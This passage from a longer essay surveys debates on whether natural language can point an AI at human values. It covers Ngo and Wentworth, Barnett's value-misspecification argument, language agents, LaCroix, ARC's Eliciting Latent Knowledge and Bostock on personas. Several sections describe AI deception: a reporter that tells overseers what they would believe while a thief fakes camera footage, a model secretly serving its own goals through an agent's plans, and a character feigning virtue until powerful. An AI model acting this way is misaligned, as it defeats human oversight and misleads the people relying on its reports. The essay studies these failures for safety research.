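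Wentworth replied that an AI may know what people mean and still not do it. Ngo agreed but considered this a separate difficulty, which he called the motivation problem: how to make an agent care about a given function of variables in its world model. Alignment would then consist of the pointers problem plus the motivation problem. People working on motivation could assume that the variables exist, so they wouldn't have to worry about cases like the ghosts.

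To show the difference, Ngo imagined someone who talks with an alien about human happiness until they share the concept. They agree on what the word refers to, but the alien doesn't care whether people are happy. Ngo argued that if this is a pointers problem, it is very different from the one posed by a child who believes in ghosts.

Wentworth also wanted a pointer to be good enough to get the AI to do what people mean. Ngo objected that what counts as good enough would then depend on how a particular AI comes to be motivated, and he described four more aliens to illustrate this.

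| Alien | How people can get it to act on a concept | What would count as a pointer |
|---|---|---|
| A | It already obeys any command it understands | A precise English phrase |
| B | By conditioning it with rewards | A few labelled examples |
| C | Only by neurosurgery | The cluster of neurons that holds the concept, and how it relates to the neurons around it |
| D | Only by millennia of artificial selection | A millennium of supervision |

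Ngo thought that if all four understand happiness equally well, but the pointer still has to be a phrase for one and a map of neurons for another, then "pointer" has become a name for a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth answered that somebody still has to make sure that the phrase, the examples or the neurons single out the intended thing.

A fine-tuned language model resembles a mixture of A and B. Developers use examples and scores to train it to follow instructions, and users then instruct it in plain English. Ngo's argument applies most directly to the users' instructions.

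The argument has two premises. A capable AI's world model contains a counterpart for each variable that people care about, and an English expression picks out that counterpart. Another commenter complained that Ngo had stated the second premise without arguing for it. An AI's concept of a fusion power generator might include only what matters for efficient fusion, while a person's concept includes safety precautions. The AI and the person would use the same words for different concepts, much as physicists have used "gravity" for different things in successive theories. In 2020, Ngo could only predict how well future systems would understand people.

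### Asking a model what is good

By 2023 the prediction could be tested on GPT-4. After OpenAI released the model, another reader returned to Wentworth's essay and argued that building language models had more or less solved the problem of telling a machine what we really mean. If someone asks a robot controlled by a language model to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table. It doesn't fetch other butter from farther away, or turn the universe into computers to make sure it has succeeded. The reader asked at what point between a mediocre system and an excellent one this understanding was supposed to get lost.

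Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful version of the case. It depends on distinguishing three things that designers might achieve:

- Understanding: the AI can work out what people value. This may be of no use to anyone else, because the AI could lie about it or stay silent.
- Value identification: people have an explicit function that they can apply to any outcome to find out how good it is.
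- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

Barnett accepts that MIRI's writers never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that they always expected it to be hard to make an AI care about those values. He claims that they also expected value identification to be hard, and that language models have made it much easier.

Some evidence supports his account of the history. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish comes true in ways that leave her dead or badly hurt. He hadn't specified that she should be unharmed, or many other things he took for granted. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, told the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until it floods the room. Soares traced the first difficulty to the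 broom's objective, which omitted other things Mickey cared about. He distinguished specifying the right objective from making the system pursue it, and treated both as serious problems.

Barnett's argument then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what people intend when their literal words say something else.
2. It gives these judgements openly, as text, and they are nearly as good as an average person's.
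3. A program could therefore soon ask a successor to GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and use the answers as a value function.
4. So it is easier than MIRI's writers suggested to specify human values about as well as people can judge them.

Step 4 sets the standard at ordinary human judgement. Barnett defends this by noting that Yudkowsky's parable was about the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary brain already contains. One critic replied that the more powerfully a system optimises an objective, the more exact that objective has to be. A value function only as good as the judge with the photographs would not be exact enough, since harm became almost certain in that example once the AI could pick the best-looking plan from a large enough set.

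### Counting the bits

A commenter restated the dispute in terms of how much information it takes to specify a goal, which Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. Let $K(U)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the human value function $U$. Yudkowsky's thesis that value is complex means that $K(U)$ is large. This matters because a random guess is very unlikely to specify a complex goal. If a goal takes $n$ bits to specify, a random string of $n$ bits specifies it with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and about one in $10^{30}$ for 100.

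If the program can call a language model $M$, the relevant measure is $K(U \mid M)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $U$ using $M$. Prompting the model for what is good takes a line or two of code, so $K(U \mid M)$ may be small even though $K(U)$ is large. A short sentence could then serve as Demski's compressed pointer.

Another participant in the same discussion agreed that complexity relative to the world model is the right quantity, but argued that a short description puts rival goals within reach of training as well as the intended one. Training favours whichever goal is simple, given the model, and also earns good scores. "Say what the judge will approve of" is also easy to express in a language model's variables.

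A third objection was that a program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That program is just as short, and nobody thinks it makes alignment easier. Defenders of Barnett answered that the person on the phone would think more slowly than the AI, wouldn't know the context and couldn't take it all in, whereas a language model built into the AI could use the AI's own world model and follow its reasoning as it happens. This is a good answer, but it changes the proposal. Barnett's value function was useful because people could consult it separately from the system they were worried about. Once it is part of that system, they have to trust the system to consult it honestly.

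### Understanding was never in doubt

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He expected the difficulty to be getting human values into an AI's preferences, and said that getting them into its predictions helps only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. As Soares remembered it, too, the argument was that an AI could of course learn what people value by reading Wikipedia and watching them, and that the hard part was making it care. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

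Barnett answered that he had never accused them of doubting a superintelligence's understanding, and had said so in the essay. The disagreement is partly about timing. If machines only learned to understand people just before they became dangerous, there would be no time to use that understanding in designing them. A later review of Barnett's essay also argues that in 2007 people expected only a superintelligence to be able to extract human values, and it would kill everyone first, whereas by 2023 an ordinary language model could extract them approximately without that danger.

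Both sides can accept this history and still disagree about how much it helps that understanding arrives early. One defender of MIRI's view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Training will correct an AI with a mistaken picture of chemistry because it makes bad predictions, but an AI that doesn't care about people may still predict everything well. A critic replied that training corrects whatever the trainers choose to score. If half of the examples test how the system treats people, training will penalize bad conduct as much as mistakes about chemistry.

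The defender answered with the example of a system that trainers want to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose the system's real goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds will help. It makes just as many diamonds as a system that wants them for their own sake, so it gets the same score. The critic said that feedback becomes more detailed as a system improves, and can correct subtler mistakes, such as learning never to lie without learning the exceptions. That is plausible for mistakes that show up in behaviour, but more detailed feedback doesn't help with the two diamond makers as long as they behave identically.

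Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday moral concepts were the right target. He would rather give a powerful AI a goal such as "low impact", but he thought such goals were missing from the training data because people don't have those values. A commenter pointed out that people do write about them. If that is enough for a model to learn the concept, words can refer to a goal that almost nobody holds, which supports the language view.

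Barnett restated his claim a year later without the dispute about who had said what. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal rigidly and to its extreme, but that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI about the history, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the open question was whether powerful systems would do so robustly. That would require them to have no competing aims, to generalise correctly instead of merely seeking approval, and to keep working under much heavier optimisation.

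### Goals stored as sentences

In Barnett's proposal, a language model supplies the value function and another part of the system maximises it. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that designers could do without the function and write the goal as a sentence. They had in mind language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and keep their beliefs, goals, plans and observations in a file of ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. The program looks up his relevant memories and has the model write a plan for the day. By evening, the whole town is discussing his chances.

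They compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward.

| Intended task | What the reward or training actually covered | What the system learned | What one could tell a language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack red Lego bricks on blue ones | The height of the red brick's underside | To turn the red brick over | Put the red bricks on top of the blue ones |
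| Win a boat race | Hitting targets along the course | To circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets | Try to win the race |
| Find a yellow diagonal line in a maze | Only lines that were both yellow and diagonal | To prefer a yellow gem to a red diagonal line | Whether to look for the colour or the shape |

In the first two cases, the designers rewarded the wrong thing. In the maze, the reward was correct, but colour and shape always went together in training, so no amount of practice in that maze could have taught the system which one mattered. Length caused the same difficulty in the mortgage summaries, and a sentence can resolve it there too.

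For the argument to work, the language model has to interpret the written goal as its author meant it, including in situations the author never thought of. The model's plans also have to serve that goal and no other. Finally, the agent's actions have to follow from the sentences in its file, so that people can read those sentences to find out what it is doing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed goals of its own. When the agent's file contains an instruction to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves its own goals instead. They think such deception would be very difficult. Nobody tells the model that its answers are controlling an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people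 could read them. A trusted older model could also check each plan before the agent acts.

These replies assume a design in which the model doesn't know it is part of an agent. But a model asked for a party plan could often guess that somebody intends to carry it out. Developers can also train a model by scoring the results of its actions, as in GRPO, and the agent then depends on a numerical objective again, even though its goal is written in sentences. A written goal governs the agent only as far as training has made the model follow it.

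They also estimate what their argument is worth. An earlier estimate by Joe Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to get the chance that people lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, assuming that someone builds it:

$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10.$$

The first three factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems seek power as a result, and that they permanently disempower humanity. The last is the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. If language agents cut the first and third factors tenfold and halve the second, the result is 0.0005. If they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it is 0.019, almost forty times as high. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer both sets of cuts as illustrations. The result depends heavily on a judgement about the size of the cuts,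 which the sentences can't settle.

### Whether alignment needs language

The writers discussed so far argue that words are enough to refer to what people value. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, but says it isn't sufficient.

The first of his two arguments starts from economics. In a principal–agent problem, one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on her behalf. A homeowner wants the best price for her house, for example, while her estate agent may prefer a quick sale. An earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), sets the argument out in numbered steps, which amount to this:

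1. Principal–agent problems are primarily problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment has the same structure, so it too is primarily a problem of unequal information.
3. Solving such a problem takes some way of transferring information, and a more complex problem takes a richer one.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because people can combine a limited vocabulary into an unlimited number of messages.
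5. Sufficiently complex alignment therefore requires language.

Two cases support the first step. In a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself, even if he wants something different. Conflicting aims are therefore not enough to cause the problem, and it can also arise without them. Suppose one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it. They want the same thing, but they will probably lose unless they can talk.

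The number game fits the language view well, since a single word solves it. The homeowner's difficulty is different because her agent knows things about the market that she doesn't. She can't learn them by explaining her wishes more clearly, so he has to tell her honestly. Natural-language feedback mostly carries information from the person to the AI, so it helps more with the AI's ignorance of what the person means than with the person's ignorance of what the AI knows. The contract result also comes from an idealised model, as LaCroix acknowledges, and it assumes that the principal can enforce the contract. Finally, even if language is the richest channel people now have, someone who could read and edit an AI's internal variables, as with Ngo's alien C, might align it without a conversation.

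LaCroix's second argument compares today's objective functions with the hand-written rules of early AI. Those rules failed because nobody could write one for every situation. Modern systems learn flexibly, but their designers still have to choose a fixed objective in advance, and people's values change. Inferring the objective from behaviour doesn't avoid this problem, because many objectives fit the same behaviour and observing people takes a long time. Asking people what they want is faster and less ambiguous. This is a strong reason to use language where it's available, but it doesn't show that language is necessary.

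He doesn't think language models have supplied what is missing. In his view, they learn the form of language without its meaning, and people read the meaning into their output. He accepts that a purely functional understanding might be enough to solve some forms of misalignment. If a future model had such an understanding and proved easier to align, he would count that as evidence for his claim.

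### The genome had to manage without words

LaCroix cites children as proof that people can align the values of another intelligent agent. But a child's genome shapes some of what the child wants before parents can explain anything, and it does so without words. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the genome can't refer to concepts that a brain learns during life. A concept such as death forms through experience, and the genome can't specify in advance where in the brain it will form, so it can't directly wire up a fear of death. It can only provide simpler innate reactions, from which the fear develops through learning. A developer who fine-tunes a language model has an easier task, because the model has already learned the concepts and the developer can refer to them by name. One reader of Wentworth's essay asked whether a reward has to match the intended values exactly,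 since the human reward system doesn't and people acquire values anyway. But the values people acquire are not the ones that natural selection favoured. Barnett quotes a passage from MIRI's research agenda which points out that people who learn why sex evolved don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent. A rough reward signal can evidently produce real values, but a developer needs it to produce the intended ones.

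### How far each argument reaches

The four arguments cover the four conditions for a working pointer unevenly.

| Argument | A counterpart exists | The signal picks it out | Training ties behaviour to it | The tie survives hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Assumed of any capable AI | Assumed, from the AI's command of English | Set aside as the motivation problem | Set aside |
| Barnett | Supported for everyday moral concepts | Partly supported | Not claimed | Assumes that human-level judgement is accurate enough |
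| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Assumed | Supported where a sentence separates features that examples can't | Assumed, because the model is to serve the written goal | Assumed, with a second model checking plans |
| LaCroix | Doubted for current language models | Argues that it takes language | Not claimed | Not claimed |

The language view has its best evidence on picking out the counterpart, but even there GPT-4's answers don't show whether it is reporting what is good or what a typical person would call good. A model that did the first would agree with a model that did the second on almost every everyday question. They would disagree about the plan with the clean streets if the models had information about the killing that the person lacked.

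## The reply that words reach only the model's own variables

Critics of the language view raise three objections, all based on how words take effect through the model's own variables. First, even if an AI has a variable that matches what a person means, people may not know how to make its behaviour depend on that variable. Second, the AI may attach the person's word to a different variable. Third, if the AI is trained on people's judgements, the variable that best fits those judgements may be what the judges believe, whether or not it is true.

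### Having the variable and selecting it

Wentworth answered Ngo with an example in which developers train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button. The person promises to press it if the AI designs her a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what she wants, it has no reason to avoid side effects that she is unlikely to notice until she has pressed the button. Her promise accurately told the AI how to get a press, but it didn't make the AI care about her generator.

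Ngo agreed, but classed this as a motivation problem, since the AI did have the matching variable. Wentworth thought the word "find" understated the difficulty. A variable that matches her meaning may exist somewhere in the AI, but before the AI's builders can reward the right thing, they have to know which variable it is and how the AI represents it, or have some other way of picking it out.

For Wentworth, then, the existence of a counterpart is only one part of the pointers problem. The rest is to specify what a person means well enough that an AI following the specification would do it, assuming someone else has worked out how to make AIs follow specifications. This is why Ngo's four aliens didn't persuade him that "pointer" had become a name for a whole alignment scheme. Each alien could end up with the wrong target, for instance if a command left out something people care about that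 the alien wouldn't guess, or if the chosen neurons stopped matching the concept in new situations.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as the pointers problem. Ngo asked whether, for machine learning, it amounts to finding a training objective that rewards what people want and stopping the AI from tampering with its reward. Wentworth said he would leave out even the part about tampering. Both accept that the AI with the button is dangerous, and neither thinks clearer English would make it safe.

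They differ more over whether words can do the selecting. In the button example they can't, because the AI uses words only to predict what will earn a press. When developers have trained a model to follow instructions, however, a user's words change what it tries to do. If she asks it for a generator without hidden side effects, her request activates whatever training has tied to that phrase, but the developers' feedback had already determined what that was. Wentworth's objection therefore has little force against the user's instruction and a good deal against the training that makes the instruction work.

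Developers might instead select the variable by hand. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a proposal to find the AI's internal concept of the intended goal and the process it uses to search for plans, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. This requires tools that can reliably read a model's internal variables and a search process that can be given a new goal, whereas a real system may rely on many shortcuts that suit only its old one. The third difficulty, and the essay's main focus, is that a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. An AI aimed at a vague concept might behave well for a while and then, as it learned more, extend the concept in any of several directions.

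### One word, two variables

The same essay imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is wondering whether to eat meat. A helpful listener would work out that he cares about something closer to whether animals matter morally, and would answer that instead of the literal question. One commenter objected that "suffering" might turn out to be as confused as "soul", so we may be in the altruist's position.

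The fusion generator also appeared in the objection to Ngo that an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety precautions that ours includes. The AI with the button understood the request but had no reason to honour it. By contrast, an AI with the narrower concept could be obedient and still deliver a dangerous machine, because the machine would fit its concept of a fusion generator.

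The commenter who raised this objection compared it to the changing meaning of "gravity" and wondered how far Thomas Kuhn's work would apply. Kuhn, a historian of science, argued that rival theories can lack a common measure. Newton understood gravity as a force between masses, while Einstein understood it as the curvature of spacetime. Their followers could discuss falling apples without discovering that they meant different things by "gravity".

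Another participant then distinguished two senses in which an AI might understand what a person means:

- Translation: the AI knows what each thing in her world model corresponds to in its own, and the two refer to essentially the same things in the world.
- Prediction: the AI is very good at predicting whatever she does in response to words, such as pressing a button or saying that she is satisfied, and at using words to get her to do it.

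This participant thought Ngo had given reasons to expect prediction but had either confused it with translation or assumed that one leads to the other. The participant admitted that translation is the less clear idea, since it relies on notions like "know" and "refer". The distinction is still useful because a conversation mostly tests prediction. An AI that predicts well can agree with her on each sentence about the generator, and the missing shielding will come up only if she thinks to ask about it.

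The example is less convincing for a language model than for the systems people imagined in 2020. A language model learns the phrase "fusion power generator" from people who also write about radiation and shielding, so its concept will probably include them. But the model may not use the variable behind the phrase when it designs a generator. If developers later trained it on engineering problems and scored only the power output, it might plan with a concept that leaves out radiation and shielding while still talking about generators as people do.

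Some concepts are more likely to drift than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sorts them into three groups:

| Concepts | Examples | Will advanced AI replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Dog, table, person | Probably not, since there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use |
| Theoretical | The basic terms of physics and mathematics | Very likely, as people have replaced their own physics since the ancient Greeks |
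| Specialised | A pawn in chess | It will probably invent many new ones, in fields where people have none |

Limits on computation give some protection against drift. Predicting a cannonball's path takes far more computation with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, which favors keeping the simpler concepts where they work. However, according to the essay, this should matter less as systems become more capable. Better concepts can also greatly reduce the computation that hard problems require.

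These are judgements of plausibility, but they help to locate the risk. Most of what people value involves things like persons and homes, which fall in the safest group, but the ways a plan might damage them often involve the other two groups. A change of theory could also affect the everyday concepts themselves. The essay's example is an AI that people have successfully trained to accept correction, and that later stops believing human beings really exist.

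### What the judge believes

Even if the AI has the right concept and uses the right word for it, feedback may attach its behaviour to a closely related variable instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explained how with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

An AI operates the vault's defences. One part of it, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. Some actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that somebody has interfered with the camera. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output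 that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest about complicated ones. They describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the person's. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The translator finds the diamond's position and checks which of the person's categories it falls into.

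The human simulator ignores nearly all of this. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The defences stop the thief | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond on camera | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a faked image | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

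If training produces the simulator, asking questions adds no protection, because the AI can still get a good rating by faking the image. The simulator could also understand English very well. Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that would clarify the terms. The simulator understands questions in this sense, but it still gives the wrong answer about the faked image, however plainly people word the question.

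### What a mistake costs the true variable

As with Demski's bridge-building labels, every mistake the labellers make favours the simulator, which makes the same mistake. This advantage is easiest to calculate for an idealised learner that prefers the shortest complete description of its data. It adds the length of each rule to the length of its list of exceptions and chooses the rule with the lowest total.

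Suppose there are 10,000 labels. They always follow the judge's estimate, and the true variable disagrees with them on 1%, or 100 cases. Let $K(J)$ be the length in bits of the rule "answer with the judge's estimate" and $K(T)$ the length of the rule "answer with the truth". The first rule needs no exceptions. The second has to mark which cases the judge got wrong. With the formula for $H(p)$ that gave the information in a comparison, this costs

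$$10{,}000 \times H(0.01) \approx 10{,}000 \times 0.0808 = 808 \text{ bits},$$

or about eight bits for each mistake. The learner therefore chooses the truth only if

$$K(T) + 808 < K(J),$$

which means that the true variable has to be simpler than the judge's estimate by more than 808 bits.

That is roughly the information in a hundred characters of uncompressed text, so it is not a large handicap if one rule is much simpler than the other. But it grows with the amount of data:

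| Labels | Share the judge gets wrong | Cost to the true variable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 808 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 114 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | About 80,800 bits |
| Any number | None | 0 bits |

Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse, because a learner that uses the true variable has to account for more mistakes. The figures are based on the assumption that the mistakes follow no pattern. If the judge errs whenever a thief fakes the image, the learner can describe the exceptions more briefly. But "the truth, except where the judge would be fooled" gives the same answers as the judge's estimate, so the shorter description doesn't make the AI honest.

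Developers can avoid this problem by asking only about cases that people understand completely. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be feasible and mostly assume error-free labels. But the two rules then agree on every case, so the labels don't favor either one, and the learner's prior bias determines which it learns. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how that could go wrong. Someone asks a language model for an important insight, and the model calculates what he is most likely to believe. Its answer, which delights him, is that all problems are the fault of the people he already dislikes.

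Real training may not behave like the idealised learner, so the 808 bits of evidence in the labels don't predict what a network will learn. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, never compares the total lengths of two descriptions. It starts from the pretrained weights and moves in whatever direction reduces the current error. The result depends on how easily it can connect each variable to the output from there, and a variable that would take a long program to define may already be available in the network. Gradient descent also works through the data in batches. If 1% of cases separate the rules, a batch of 64 contains none of them with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. Developers may stop training before the network has fitted such rare cases, which would help the true variable. The network may also use one rule for some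 questions and the other for the rest.

### Which rule is easier to learn

When the labels are free of mistakes, a preference for simple rules ought to favour the direct translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator gets longer as the predictor's world model moves further from the person's, while the simulator stays the same size. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells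 behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly, and if the objects are big enough, it is the simpler rule. An AI whose variables differ greatly from ours is therefore harder to talk to and more likely to learn to tell us what we believe.

Rewarding speed looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator has to reason through the footage as a person would. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a set of training questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage. But the simulator also has a shortcut. If the thief tampers with the camera before he takes anything, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether he will steal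 it.

Another approach is to find better labels than the judge's opinion. A person could operate the vault herself, deliberately deceive the people watching, and supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits number 9, but an observer thinks of only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the case wrong, while one that imitates someone who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter will still miss an attack that uses physics no person understands. Better labels raise the standard of the judge that the AI can imitate, which leaves fewer ways to deceive people but doesn't eliminate them.

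A later proposal rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the details of the predictor's state, since a translator's answers should depend on those details. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a simulator can also earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. All these arguments concern the worst case, and ARC rejects a method if it fails in any plausible scenario. They show that training on answers doesn't guarantee a translator, but not how often it would produce one.

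### No kind superintelligence in the training text

Some words may be a problem because people have never written about a real example of what they describe. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, raises this problem for the plan to give a language model a good character and then make it far more capable than any person. Bostock accepts for the sake of argument that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer and that later training selects one of them, such as Anthropic's assistant Claude.

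Bostock compares pretraining to a betting market in which many small programs bet on the next piece of text. Programs that predict human writing well grow rich, and later training mostly moves money between programs that are already rich. This would explain why words like "helpful" and "harmless" work today. They match real differences between the characters the model can imitate, so a modest number of examples is enough to select the right characters. If the selected character is kind, it won't kick a baby out of the way to reach the coffee machine when it controls a robot.

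A superintelligence would have to weigh plans that involve concepts no human writer has had. Bostock illustrates this with made-up words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". The training text contains no benevolent superintelligence to imitate, so the model would have to extrapolate. It would do so while learning from rewards for programming and mathematics, whereas people would choose to grow through experience and reflection. Bostock expects such different processes to produce different values.

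One commenter pointed out that people who made themselves much more intelligent would have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow either, so if a lack of examples rules out this approach, it may also rule out most plans for enhancing human intelligence. Another argued that the values a model acquires early in training will probably persist as it becomes more capable, since it won't suddenly notice that it is superintelligent and start guessing how superintelligences behave. On this view, the danger is a character that only pretended to be virtuous and stops once it is powerful enough not to need to. A third suggested aiming first for human-level AI safety researchers, whose kind of character is well represented in the text, and leaving most of the remaining work to them.

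The point about persistence weakens Bostock's argument considerably, because a model can carry a disposition into new situations without a description of someone who has already done so. But this doesn't settle what "kind" would require where the word has no established use. Aiming for human-level researchers avoids that question for a while, because the words then need to apply only where people have already used them. Bostock admits to not knowing exactly how human values form, so the essay gives a reason to expect some divergence, but not a way to tell how much.

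### How the language side can answer

Defenders can answer the objection about selection by saying that nobody needs to find the variable. One commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argued that a language model already infers from its prompt what kind of person is writing and what that person would decide. People can therefore select the relevant part of its world model by asking it what humans would collectively want it to do. The commenter cited Constitutional AI as a version of this that has had moderate success, but conceded that a stray passage in the context can easily make the model do something else. The commenter thought this might be a good reason to locate the internal variables after all, to check that the model is still using them.

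On words that match different variables, the same commenter replied that an AI doesn't have to share our concepts as long as it knows what we mean by them. A language model formed its world model to work out what people mean and what they will say next, so it would understand even our mistaken concepts, as it understands unicorns. If it can also predict people's answers to hypothetical questions, the person who wants a generator can ask whether one without shielding would satisfy her, and the model should answer no. This would resolve any difference she could recognise once somebody described it to her, but it helps less when the description needs concepts she lacks.

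The objection about judges is the hardest to answer with words alone. A person could ask the reporter for the truth rather than for what she would believe, but a reporter that simulates her would still answer with what she would believe. The best reply is that people can compare a reporter's answers across many cases, even when they don't know the truth in any of them. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a harmless-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time. The predictor has learned this, but people put the chance at 1%. The defences also have a 1% chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond will look safe about half the time.

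A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and rarely supposes that both happened. The simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time, a successful defence 25% of the time, and both together only 0.5% of the time, although unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a defence 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. Training could penalise the simulator for its mismatch without any labels from cases that fooled the judge. Christiano and colleagues also describe how a reporter might start from a simulated person's beliefs and still cheat on this test, so the test makes simulation harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out.

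## The conditional view: words work where people and models share variables

A word may refer to the same thing for a person and an AI in some cases but not in others. Temperature is useful for predicting how a gas will behave, so a person and an AI will probably both have a variable for it, however different the rest of their world models. Nobody has a similar reason to keep track of ghosts. If this view is correct, the language view holds for some of what people value and its critics are right about the rest, depending on which variables people and AIs can be expected to share. Wentworth has since worked on this question with another alignment researcher, David Lorell.

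### What happens when someone hears a word

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) take the meaning of a sentence to be a set of values for variables in the listener's world model. Suppose Carol is telling Alice a story and says that the fox jumped. The fox in Alice's world model then jumps. Something in her brain, which Wentworth and Lorell call a "magic box", has turned the words into such a set of values, and she has updated on them as she would on any other evidence.

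Bob is listening too, and his own magic box sets the values of variables in his world model. He and Alice can discuss the story only if what he has in mind somehow matches what she has in mind. But the variables belong to separate models, and it isn't obvious what would count as a match. Even if Alice and Bob each found the shortest computer program that predicts their experience, the two programs might work quite differently inside.

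This is the pointers problem with a second person in place of the AI, and people evidently solve it every day. Wentworth and Lorell want to find the class of variables that makes this possible. The class has to be rich enough to cover everyday words, but small enough that a child can learn a word from a few examples. One person's variables must also have equivalents among another person's.

### How many things could "dog" mean?

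Children seem to learn what "dog" means from a handful of examples. If the word could mean any of $2^{100}$ equally likely things, a child would need 100 bits of information to learn which. She would need 100 examples if each one ruled out half of the remaining candidates. With three such examples, she could choose among only eight candidates.

The true number of conceivable meanings is far greater than $2^{100}$. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a child who receives a million bits of visual input and could attach a word to any function of it. The input can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ values, and a yes-or-no concept includes or excludes each one, so there are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ possible concepts. To pick one, the child would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits of information. That number has about 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe has around 80.

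On this view, words can attach to only a tiny fraction of the variables in a person's world model, so a child must do most of the learning before she hears a word. She has already sorted animals into kinds by looking at them, and she can learn from a single example which kind people call "dog".

The assumption that an example only halves the candidates is too pessimistic. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, attribute fast learning to people combining prior knowledge of plausible meanings with the statistical pattern of the examples. Suppose a child hears a new word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, and one dog in ten is a Dalmatian. Three Dalmatians in a row would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if the word meant "dog" but would be certain if it meant "Dalmatian", so the examples favour "Dalmatian" by a thousand to one, or about ten bits. That is much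 more than the three bits from halving the candidates three times, but still far less than 100.

Children also learn less from a few examples than the argument requires. Carey (2011) writes in *Beyond Fast Mapping* that nobody ever believed children typically form a word's full meaning after one or a few exposures. They form a partial meaning quickly, then take a long time to approach the adult one. For some words, such as number words, they may need concepts they don't yet have. For example, a child may know that "gazelle" names an animal but not which animal (*Word Learning*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Adults who learn made-up words from ambiguous scenes also often fail to identify the exact meaning, but they can tell which of two new scenes the word fits better.

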